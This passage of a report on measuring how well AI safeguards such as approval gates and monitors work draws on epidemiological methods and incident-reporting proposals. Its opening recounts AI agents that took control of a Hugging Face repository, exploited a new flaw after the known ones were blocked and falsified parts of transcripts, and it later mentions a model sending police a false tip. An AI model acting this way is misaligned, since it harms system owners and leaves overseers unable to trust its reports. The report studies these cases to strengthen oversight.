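Flagging an action does not stop it. The alert of 27 June led staff to the agents' message board, and they decided that the tests could go on. On 5 July, after the repository had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began exploiting a different flaw. A monitor prevents harm only if several things go right:

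P(stopped) = P(flagged) × P(staff act in time, if flagged) × P(their action works, if they act)

If these probabilities were 95%, 60% and 70%, the monitor would stop only 40% of such attacks. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm that a serious alert is false within 30 minutes, which should raise the second probability.

OpenAI's claim about its current monitoring also needs a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every test would have caught the breach too. A monitor that developers adjusted after studying an incident also tends to do better on that incident than on the next one.

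Unlike crash investigators, AI developers can run the same task again with the safeguard switched on. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that giving agents the instructions and software setup from its commercial coding product could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. Such experiments provide better evidence than an expert's opinion. A faithful rerun would have to include the message board, since many agents joined the attack only after finding others there.

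Outsiders could check only part of this account. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. METR could not rerun the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved because OpenAI had locked it away. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR says that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators and that this affected its drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. It has also called for independent root-cause investigations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

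Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Because the transcripts were so long, METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught them making mistakes, including one that missed a large amount of data, and expects that they made others.

### Hindsight and the missing successes

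Warnings look clearer in hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But whether staff should have stopped the tests on 27 June depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

An evaluator can reduce hindsight bias by mixing alerts that preceded harm with alerts that did not, hiding the outcomes, and asking reviewers which tests they would have stopped. Suppose they would stop 8 of 10 tests that ended in harm and 45 of 90 that did not. Reviewers who knew the outcomes might say they would have stopped all 10 of the harmful tests and none of the other 90, which would make the alerts look far more useful than they were.

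Incident records also omit the incidents that a safeguard prevented. Investigators could find that reviewers approved the action in 20 of the adopters' 32 recorded incidents and that engineers bypassed the gate in the other 12. That would help the companies improve the gate, but it would not show how often the gate works. CAST's method avoids this problem when it is used to score a new measure, because the accidents come from before the measure existed, when it could not have prevented any.

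The same gap affects conclusions about causes. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014) draws on 18 accidents and incidents in which pilots lost control of a plane. Poor adherence to standard procedures was a factor in 15 of them, or 83%. That would be little evidence that departing from procedures is dangerous if crews also did so on 80% of safe flights, but strong evidence if they did so on only 10%. The team recommended that airlines measure how well crews follow procedures, which would supply the rate for safe flights.

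### What near misses add

Near misses can show that a safeguard is weakening before anyone is hurt. The FAA describes a system that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that pilots thought some of its warnings were wrong and were starting to take the system less seriously. CAST made changes to reduce the false warnings, and reports of them fell. Reviewers at an approval gate could lose patience in the same way if most of the actions they check are harmless, and a log of their decisions would help reveal this.

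The ratio of near misses to harms is much less useful for comparing companies, because the safeguard itself creates many of the near-miss records. Suppose two groups of companies run the same number of agent tasks:

| | With a gate | Without a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions | 45 | No log of attempts |
| Recorded harms | 5 | 20 |

An analyst who adds up all the records gets 50 events with the gate and 20 without it, so the gate appears to make agents 2.5 times as dangerous. The companies with the gate also have nine near misses for every harm, while those without it appear to have no near misses. Agents at the companies without the gate may attempt just as many dangerous actions, but those companies record an attempt only if it causes harm.

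The gate blocked 45 of 50 actions, but this means it prevented 90% of harm only if every blocked action would have caused harm. If the two groups are otherwise alike and record all their harms, the gate reduced harms from 20 to 5, or by 75%. In that case, only 15 of the 45 blocked actions would have caused harm. The other 30 might include harmless requests, or an agent trying the same deletion several times. But if the companies without a gate recorded only 40% of their harms, their true number would be 50, and the gate would have prevented 90%.

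The companies with the gate can replay blocked actions on a copy of their systems to see which ones cause harm. If 15 of the 45 do, the gate prevented 15 of the 20 harms that would have happened without it, or 75%. The companies without a gate can start logging the irreversible actions their agents request, without blocking them, so that both groups have a record of attempts.

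## Testing for hidden bias and stating its possible size

The methods described so far may still leave a bias that nobody has measured. One way to look for it is to repeat the analysis on something the safeguard could not have changed. If the safeguard seems to have an effect there, something is wrong with the analysis. Epidemiologists call this check a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Lipsitch and colleagues with popularising the term in 2010. A negative control outcome is an event that the safeguard cannot affect, such as a lost laptop in a study of approval gates. A negative control exposure is a measure that cannot affect the incidents under study, such as a watermark on AI-generated images.

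### Flu vaccination before the flu season

Many studies had found that older people who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) extends the comparison to the periods before and after the season, using eight years of data on 72,527 people aged 65 or over. The figures below are the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people.

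| | Before the season | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia or flu | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The vaccine seemed to work best before much flu was circulating. According to the paper, this was because relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated.

The bias seems to have faded over the winter, perhaps because many of the frailest unvaccinated people died early on. If it faded steadily, its size during the season would be roughly midway between the other two figures on a ratio scale:

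√(0.39 × 0.74) = 0.54

Bias alone is enough to account for the observed ratio of 0.56. The same calculation for hospital admissions gives 0.83, and the observed ratio was 0.82. The vaccine may still work, because flu causes only some winter deaths and a real effect on those could be too small to see in the total.

Adjusting for people's diagnoses moved the ratios further from 1 in all three periods and did not remove the bias. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, which covers about 140,000 older people in Manitoba over six seasons, reports the same pattern. The apparent protection was highest before flu season, and both regression adjustment and propensity scores increased it. Without the pre-season check, an analyst might have found this increase reassuring.

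Some researchers dispute this interpretation. According to *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, Nichol and colleagues objected that frail people often do get vaccinated. Hak and colleagues suggested that some flu circulates outside the season and can contribute to deaths months later. But a little early flu could hardly make a vaccine look more effective before the season than at its peak. The review also cites Wong and colleagues, who found that the off-season effect disappeared when they used an instrumental variable.

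### Multi-factor authentication and ransom payments

In a similar example from cybersecurity, Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites a finding that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. The extra login check may keep attackers out, but it has no obvious effect on whether a firm pays once they have locked its files. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms with multi-factor authentication have more mature security, which also helps them recover without paying. If so, that maturity could also explain some of the difference in break-ins between firms with and without multi-factor authentication.

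Alternatively, authentication may reduce payment by protecting backups. Attackers may try to delete a firm's backups before demanding money, and an extra login check on the backup system could stop them. Cyentia Institute's *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1*, an analysis of 1,288 ransomware investigations, found that the ability to recover from backups reduced the likelihood of payment more than any other factor. If authentication does affect payment in this way, payment would not be a valid negative control.

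Even if the gap is valid, it is only a sign of possible bias. An analyst should not use the ratio of 69 to 81 (0.85) to correct an estimate for break-ins, because maturity may affect recovery much more than it affects break-ins.

### Negative controls for an approval gate

According to Bots and colleagues, a negative control must have no causal link with the safeguard (or, for a control exposure, with the incidents), and it must be subject to the same biases as the comparison under study. Researchers often neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the biases should be the same.

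To test for unequal recording, the analyst needs a control event that people find and report in the same way as the incidents. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, discuss a study of high blood potassium that used bone fractures as its control. High potassium seldom causes symptoms, so doctors find it through blood tests, whereas people with fractures usually seek emergency care. More frequent blood tests in one group would reveal more cases of high potassium but no more fractures, so the control would miss the bias. They suggest using another blood measurement instead, such as cholesterol.

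Lost laptops have the same weakness as fractures. An employee soon notices a missing laptop, but nobody may notice a slow leak of customer records without reading the logs. Other controls for the approval gate have different weaknesses:

| Negative control | What an association could reveal | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent errors that the gate does not cover, such as wrong sales figures | Differences in care, recording or task counts | Reviewers also correct these errors, or agents do more ungated work to avoid the gate |
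| Harmful deletions and payments after a company chooses the gate but before it starts | Differences that existed before the gate | Engineers change their behaviour in advance, or a run of bad luck prompted the choice |
| Lost laptops per employee | Differences in general care or willingness to report | Only one group has software that reports missing laptops automatically |
| Watermarks on AI-generated images | Careful companies have fewer agent incidents whatever they adopt | The watermarking product also logs agents' actions, or companies use it only because a law requires it |

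The wrong sales figures, used earlier to estimate the gate's effect, only test for bias here. The period before the gate starts can also reveal bias, like the months before the flu season, because the gate cannot yet have an effect. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a similar check in a study of COVID-19 vaccines among US veterans. The vaccines could not plausibly prevent infection within ten days, so any apparent protection in that period would indicate bias. Checking the period before the gate would miss any bias that begins with the gate, such as reviewers noticing incidents that would otherwise go unrecorded.

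### When a negative control finds nothing

A ratio near 1 for the negative control does not rule out bias. *Negative controls*, a 2023 paper on their limitations, points out that opposing biases can cancel out. Suppose adopters lose 20% fewer laptops than non-adopters but are 25% more likely to report each loss. The ratio of reported losses is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the control shows no bias. But if adopters record four times as large a share of their agent incidents as non-adopters do, the biases in the main comparison will not cancel out.

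The control may also have too few events. With five lost laptops in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.29 to 3.45, which is too wide to rule out a bias that would make a useless gate appear to halve incidents. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result.

They also warn that negative controls can miss errors that make a real effect look smaller, such as misclassified records. An analyst can check for these errors with a positive control, which is a change with a known effect. For example, making agents' access to a database read-only prevents them from deleting its tables. If a company makes this change and its records show no fall in deletions, those records are unlikely to show the effect of a gate. Cruise's suspension was effectively a positive control for the AI Incident Database, whose count of self-driving incidents did not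 fall when Cruise's cars left the road.

With many negative controls, an analyst can estimate how large the bias usually is and allow for it. Suppose a study finds 26 recorded incidents at companies with a gate and 52 at similar companies without one, over the same number of tasks. The rate ratio is 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.80, and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.24. If the gate had no effect and there were no bias, chance would produce a ratio at least this far from 1 about 0.4% of the time.

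Now suppose that 40 negative controls in the same data have an average ratio of 0.8. After allowing for chance, the logarithms of their ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3. The analyst compares the study's result with this distribution instead of with 1:

z = (ln 0.5 − ln 0.8) / √(0.24² + 0.3²) = −1.2

Chance and bias together would now produce a result this extreme about 22% of the time. This calibration needs many controls. The paper that introduced it used 37 for one example and 67 for the other, and few sources of AI incident data cover that many unrelated kinds of event. Bots and colleagues point out that calibration also makes it easier to miss a real effect.

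### The E-value

An analyst without a good negative control can still calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value to measure this, and *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains it.

The E-value comes from a limit on how much bias a confounder can cause. Suppose the confounder is a times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the incident rate by b. If the safeguard has no effect, the largest rate ratio the confounder can produce is:

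ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the value of a and b, when they are equal, that makes this limit match the observed ratio R:

E² / (2E − 1) = R, so E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst inverts it first. A ratio of 0.5 becomes 2, and the E-value is:

2 + √(2 × 1) = 3.4

Careless permission settings, for example, could explain the whole result if they were 3.4 times as common among non-adopters and made incidents 3.4 times as frequent. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger. If careless settings were only 2.5 times as common among non-adopters, they would have to make incidents six times as frequent. If they were no more than twice as common, they could not explain the whole result, however much they raised the incident rate.

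These figures are minimums, and a confounder that meets them may still not fully explain the result. If 60% of non-adopters' tasks had careless settings, compared with about 18% of adopters' tasks, the settings would be 3.4 times as common among non-adopters. If careless settings also made incidents 3.4 times as frequent, they alone would produce a ratio of 0.58, not 0.5.

One criticism of the E-value is that it adds no information, because a rate ratio of 0.5 always gives 3.4, whether the study was careful or careless. Readers may also take a high E-value as proof that confounding is not a problem. To guard against misuse, VanderWeele and Mathur recommend in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* that researchers also report an E-value for the confidence interval, name specific confounders the study might have missed, and compare the E-value with the strength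 of known factors.

Following this advice makes the gate's result look less secure. The end of the interval nearest to 1 is 0.80. Its inverse is 1.25, which gives an E-value of only 1.8. If the interval included 1, no confounding would be needed to explain the result.

Security maturity is a useful benchmark for hidden factors. In the invented example, the share of tasks run by less mature companies is twice as large among non-adopters as among adopters, and less mature companies have twice the incident rate of more mature ones. A hidden factor of the same strength could bias the ratio by a factor of at most (2 × 2) / (2 + 2 − 1) = 1.33. Removing that bias would raise the ratio from 0.5 to at most 0.67, so the hidden factor could account for only part of the gate's apparent effect.

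There may also be several hidden confounders. Three independent ones, each as strong as maturity, could together explain the whole result, because 0.5 × 1.33³ is about 1.2. The E-value can allow for this if analysts treat 3.4 as the combined strength of all the confounders, but few would have a good sense of whether that is large.

### How much unequal recording would matter

The E-value covers only unmeasured confounding. It gives no protection against unequal recording, which can explain the same result much more easily:

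observed ratio = true ratio × (adopters' recording probability / non-adopters' recording probability)

If adopters record half as large a share of their incidents as non-adopters do, an observed ratio of 0.5 means a true ratio of 1, and the gate has no effect. A confounder would need to be stronger than this twofold difference to produce the same observed ratio, with a risk ratio of 3.4 for its association with adoption and another of 3.4 for its association with incidents.

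The analyst will rarely know the exact difference in recording but may be able to defend a range. Suppose the adopters' recording probability is between 0.8 and 2 times the non-adopters'. Dividing the observed ratio of 0.5 by these limits gives a true ratio between 0.25 and 0.63, so the gate still appears to work. It is best to choose the range before seeing the result, because an analyst who wants the gate to work could otherwise end the range just short of the value that removes the effect.

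This range leaves out chance. If companies have planted test events, the analyst can include the uncertainty in both the incident counts and the tests. In the invented example, correcting the 32 and 10 recorded incidents with the planted tests described earlier, in which adopters caught 20 of 50 events and non-adopters 5 of 50, gives a ratio of 0.4. On a logarithmic scale, the variances add:

variance from incident counts = 1/32 + 1/10 = 0.131

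variance from planted tests = (1/20 − 1/50) + (1/5 − 1/50) = 0.210

95% interval = exp(ln 0.4 ± 1.96 × √0.341) = 0.13 to 1.26

Dividing by 0.8 to correct for the adopters' greater maturity gives an estimate of 0.5 for the gate's true effect, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.57. This treats the 0.8 as exact and assumes that the planted events resemble real incidents, so the true uncertainty is greater. A confidence interval based only on the incident counts would have been much too narrow, because over 60% of the variance comes from the tests.

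### Studies with opposite biases

Analysts can also use triangulation, which means comparing results from at least two approaches to the same causal question. The approaches must have different and largely unrelated main sources of bias, and ideally these biases run in opposite directions (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017, *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*).

One study of the gate could compare companies with and without it, counting only large losses that customers are sure to report. Both groups should record these losses at nearly the same rate, but if adopters are more mature in ways the study doesn't measure, the gate would look more effective than it is. A second study could compare companies' internal logs before and after they introduced the gate. Stable differences in maturity between companies would cancel out, but the gate's reviewers would notice more incidents,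 which would make the gate look less effective than it is.

Suppose the first study finds a ratio of 0.45 and the second finds 0.6. If these are the main biases, and chance has little effect, the true ratio lies between the two. The second study is better evidence that the gate works, because its main bias would make the benefit look smaller. The first study gives an upper limit on the benefit.

This reasoning fails if the analyst is wrong about the direction of either study's bias. If companies introduced the gate after an unusually bad year, regression to the mean would make the second study too favourable as well, and the true ratio could be above 0.6. The studies might also differ because the gate works better on large losses than on small ones, in which case they would not be estimating the same effect.

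Lawlor and colleagues do not count several statistical adjustments of the same data as triangulation. With the inaccurate maturity questionnaire described earlier, stratification, regression and propensity scores would all give about 0.43 instead of 0.5, and their agreement would make the wrong estimate more convincing. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers choose complementary approaches at the start. Otherwise they could keep adding studies until enough of them agreed.

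### Grading an incident study

A regulator needs a consistent way to judge other people's studies of a safeguard. Health researchers use a tool called ROBINS-I to grade the risk of bias in a result from a non-randomised study as low, moderate, serious or critical. Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025) explains that the new version suggests grades based on assessors' answers to set questions and covers immortal time bias, which the 2016 version omitted.

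Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*, tell assessors to grade a result as critical before starting the full assessment if the two groups' outcomes were measured so differently that nobody can interpret the difference. Reviews of the evidence should generally leave out critical results. The raw comparison in the invented example would probably be graded critical, because adopters recorded 40% of their incidents and non-adopters recorded 10%.

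The study with 26 and 52 incidents might do better. Suppose it used companies' own logs and adjusted for a maturity questionnaire. Its assessment could look like this:

| Source of bias | What the study did | Plausible grade |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Adjusted for maturity but not for how risky the agents' work was | Serious |
| Classification of the safeguard | Took the gate's dates from system settings saved at the time | Low |
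| Selection | Followed every eligible deployment from the start | Low |
| Missing data | Lost a tenth of companies, which may have withheld their logs after bad incidents | Serious |
| Measurement of incidents | Relied on staff who knew which teams had the gate | Serious |
| Choice of result | Published no analysis plan in advance | Moderate |

Auditors who searched both groups' logs in the same way, without knowing which teams had the gate, could greatly improve the grade for measurement.

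Assessors can also record the likely direction of each bias, which matters as much as the grade. If the gate's reviewers caused more incidents to be logged, the gate would look less effective than it is. The study still found half as many incidents with the gate, so this bias would not be a reason to doubt that the gate helps.

A weakness of ROBINS-I is that a study that tested for hidden bias and found some can get a worse grade than one that did not test for it. If a study used no negative controls, and nothing else suggests serious uncontrolled confounding, assessors answer "no" when asked whether there are signs of such confounding. Assessors of incident studies should ask for at least one negative control, and should not count the lack of one in a study's favor.

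## How many incidents are needed and what each record must contain

A study can be free of bias and still have too few incidents to detect a safeguard's effect. In the invented example, companies recorded 32 incidents with the approval gate and 10 without it. Even if an analyst corrected exactly for every bias, a standard significance test would miss the gate's effect about half the time.

### Sample size for a halved rate

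Suppose two groups run the same number of agent tasks, and the gate halves the incident rate. If the group without the gate records b incidents, the group with it should record about b/2. The variance of the log rate ratio is the sum of one over each count:

variance = 1/b + 1/(b/2) = 3/b

Analysts usually want an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level. The true log ratio must then be 2.80 standard errors from zero. Reaching significance takes 1.96 of these, and the other 0.84 ensures that chance pulls the estimate back below that line only one time in five. The log of 0.5 is −0.693, so:

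0.693 = 2.80 × √(3/b)

b = 3 × (2.80/0.693)² ≈ 49

The study needs about 49 recorded incidents without the gate and 25 with it. If companies record only 10% of their incidents, about 490 must happen without the gate and 245 with it. At the non-adopters' rate of 50 true incidents per million tasks, that takes almost 10 million tasks in each group. If companies recorded every incident, each group would need fewer than 1 million tasks, so good logging can save an evaluator years of waiting.

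Weaker safeguards need far more data:

| Share of incidents prevented | Recorded incidents without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 49 | 25 |
| 20% | 355 | 284 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 |

The AI Incident Database added 11 agent and security entries over three months in mid-2026. At that rate, collecting 74 would take about 20 months, even if every entry recorded whether a gate was in place.

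These figures are minimums. A faulty model update can cause failures at many companies in the same week. If such clusters double the variance of the counts, the study needs twice as many incidents. Correcting for unequal recording adds further uncertainty.

### When nothing has gone wrong

A company with no incidents can still put an upper limit on its incident rate. If incidents happen at a rate of r per task, the probability of seeing none in n tasks is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when:

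r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A company with no recorded incidents in 1 million tasks can be 95% confident that its incident rate is below 3 per million, provided it would have noticed and recorded any that occurred. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each incident has only a probability p of being recorded, the upper limit for n tasks is 3/(np), so a 10% recording probability raises the limit to 30 per million.

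Under the rule, a year without a catastrophe shows only that catastrophes happen fewer than three times a year on average. Using the rule to show that the rate is below one in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe, with no change in the models or their uses.

Comparing two groups doesn't help if neither has had a catastrophe, because the rate ratio is then zero divided by zero. If the groups have equal exposure and the protected group has had no incidents, the other group must have had at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Five are too few because, even if the safeguard did nothing, all five would fall in the same group one time in 16 (6.25%).

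Evidence about safeguards against catastrophe therefore has to come from smaller incidents, near misses and deliberate tests. Anyone who uses this evidence has to argue that the smaller events have the same causes as a catastrophe would. For example, a reviewer who catches careless deletions may not catch an agent that is hiding what it does.

### The fields a record needs

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safety mitigations among the uses of incident reports, along with preventing repeats and estimating insurance risks. Evaluation requires information that is often unnecessary for the other uses. For example, an analyst must know how many tasks a company's agents ran to calculate an incident rate, but engineers can fix a confusing approval screen without that number.

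| Field | Error it helps to remove |
|---|---|
| Safeguard, its version, what it covered and whether it was active | Treating different gates as one, or blaming a gate that was off |
| Exposure, such as tasks and irreversible actions per month | Mistaking growth in use for growth in risk |
| Dates of occurrence, detection and report | Assigning incidents to the wrong period, or mistaking late reports for a fall |
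| How somebody found the incident | Surveillance bias, when the gate's reviewers find incidents that others would miss |
| Near misses, and what stopped each one | Counting a safeguard's successes as failures |
| Comparison incidents, which the safeguard cannot affect | Differences in recording and general care between groups |

The first two fields also need a separate file with one row per deployment per month, including months without incidents. A form that companies fill in only after an incident would miss those months.

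The dates on which an incident occurs, is detected and is reported can be months apart. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If the company had introduced a safeguard against such messages in August, an analyst who used the detection or reporting date would wrongly count the tip as a failure of that safeguard.

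### What current rules and proposals would collect

New York's RAISE Act requires very little of this information. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists four items for each report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

The U.S. House bill *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give designated developers seven days to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Reports would include the date of discovery and any known safeguard failure. They would cover a near miss only if it was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to" the developer's safeguards, such as a user's lack of skill. This would limit paperwork, but the records would omit cases in which safeguards prevented an incident.

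Federal guidance from October 2026 defines near misses more broadly. As Hoefer describes it, a near miss is any event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one, which could include an attempt that a safeguard stopped. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents, including retaining evidence and validating monitors. Analysts could estimate detection capacity if developers validated their monitors with planted incidents and published the share that the monitors caught.

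A second bill, H.R. 9333, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would set up a voluntary national database of AI flaws. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy, whether or not anyone is harmed. A badly designed approval screen could be a single flaw that causes no incidents or hundreds, so a list of flaws cannot provide an incident rate. The bill leaves NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop definitions and reporting formats with others, so the database could still include useful fields. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

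GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 think-tank brief, makes seven recommendations. Several would fill gaps in the data, including mandatory reports of near misses, coverage of training and internal use, and better ways to trace incidents to the responsible agent. The brief also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, which would be the natural place to require records of exposure and safeguard status. It also recommends checking that developers carry out their planned fixes, which could produce a dated record of new safeguards. Analysts using those dates would have to allow for regression to the mean, because each fix would follow an incident.

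Companies that use agents hold most of the information about the approval gate, and rules for model developers would miss it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore recommend reporting throughout the supply chain. They point out that the developer of an open model, which anybody can download and run, often cannot see what goes wrong. They also recommend common standards and cheaper reporting, since the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

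Insurers could collect data from many of these companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a shared database of claims, near misses and public reports, with a draft list of fields:

| | RAISE Act reports | AI Incident Reporting Act | Insurers' database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard and whether active | No | Known failures | No separate field |
| Exposure | No | No | No |
| Dates | Incident | Discovery | Start and end of incident |
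| How somebody found it | No | No | No |
| Near misses | Some deception by models | Only if no safeguard stopped them | Yes |
| Comparison incidents | No | No | Other kinds of claim |

The gaps in the insurers' database are the most likely to be filled. The same report advises insurers to ask customers about their safeguards and to work with model providers to track how much customers use AI. If insurers linked this information to claims, they would have the exposure and safeguard status of every policyholder, including those with no incidents. Anonymisation would have to preserve the link, for example by giving each company a fixed code. Insurers would also have to share the data, and the report acknowledges that they have often withheld information that might give them a pricing advantage.

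### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Companies also have a legal reason to keep poor records. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written account of harm can become evidence against the company that wrote it. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, cites a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. He notes that many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which don't explicitly describe harm.

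He advises companies to collect incident information internally and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could produce a better approval screen, but a list of requirements would not show how often the old screen had failed. Involving lawyers could also make a gate look more effective than it is, if companies with cautious lawyers adopt gates sooner and write down fewer incidents.

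A safe harbour law would protect companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends pilot schemes. The AI Incident Reporting Act would prevent anyone from using a developer's report as evidence against it in court or obtaining the report through legal discovery. It would also bar governments from using the report to regulate the developer, except to address risks to public safety or national security or to enforce the reporting rules.

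The bill allows lawsuits over the underlying incident that rely on information obtained independently, which largely prevents companies from escaping responsibility by reporting first. The narrow scope of the protection is a bigger problem for evaluation. It covers only reports and material created solely to prepare them, so a company's ordinary logs of tasks, approvals and refusals, which an analyst needs most, would get no new protection. The bill also exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests, so outside researchers would need another way to see them.

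Good records can also help a company in court. McGregor argues that incident reporting is the best way to support a claim that a technology is getting safer. A company has a much stronger defence if it can show that incidents fell from 40 to 20 per million tasks after it introduced a gate than if it can show only a count of 80 incidents.

### What developers can do with their own logs

Developers and companies that use agents can run good evaluations without waiting for new laws. The simplest option is to introduce the gate to teams in a random order. Suppose a company has 60 similar teams and draws lots to decide which 15 get the gate in each month from February to May. In February, March and April, it can compare teams that have the gate with teams that don't yet have it in the same month. If the gate halves incidents, this design needs about a fifth more recorded incidents than giving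 half the teams the gate for all three months.

If the company assigned each deletion separately to the group with or without a gate, an engineer could resubmit a deletion that a reviewer had refused until it landed in the group without one. The company should therefore assign whole teams, and the analysis must then allow for differences between teams.

If every team already has the gate, the company can run a temporary holdout by switching it off for a random few. This deliberately exposes people to risk, so it is suitable only for harms that the company can reverse or fully compensate, and the company should decide in advance how many incidents would end the test. A small holdout takes longer but causes less harm:

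| Share of tasks without the gate | Recorded incidents without it | Recorded incidents with it | Recorded incidents the gate would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 20 | 90 | 10 |

The 10% holdout needs about twice as many tasks in total. If the company records only a tenth of its incidents, the true number of preventable incidents is ten times the number in the last column, so it should improve its logging first.

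For more serious harms, a company can randomly assign teams to the current gate or to one with a clearer approval screen. Nobody loses protection, but the result measures the benefit of the new screen, not the benefit of having a gate.

Outsiders need access before the results are known, because otherwise a company could publish only the trials that went well. The company could give independent reviewers the random assignments, the definition of an incident and the analysis plan before the rollout begins. Afterwards, monthly totals of tasks and incidents for each trial group would be enough to calculate the rate ratio, and would give attackers little help. The reviewers would also need a random sample of logs from both groups to check those totals. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on documenting and minimising conflicts of interest, and one useful standard would bar the company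 from vetoing publication of the result.
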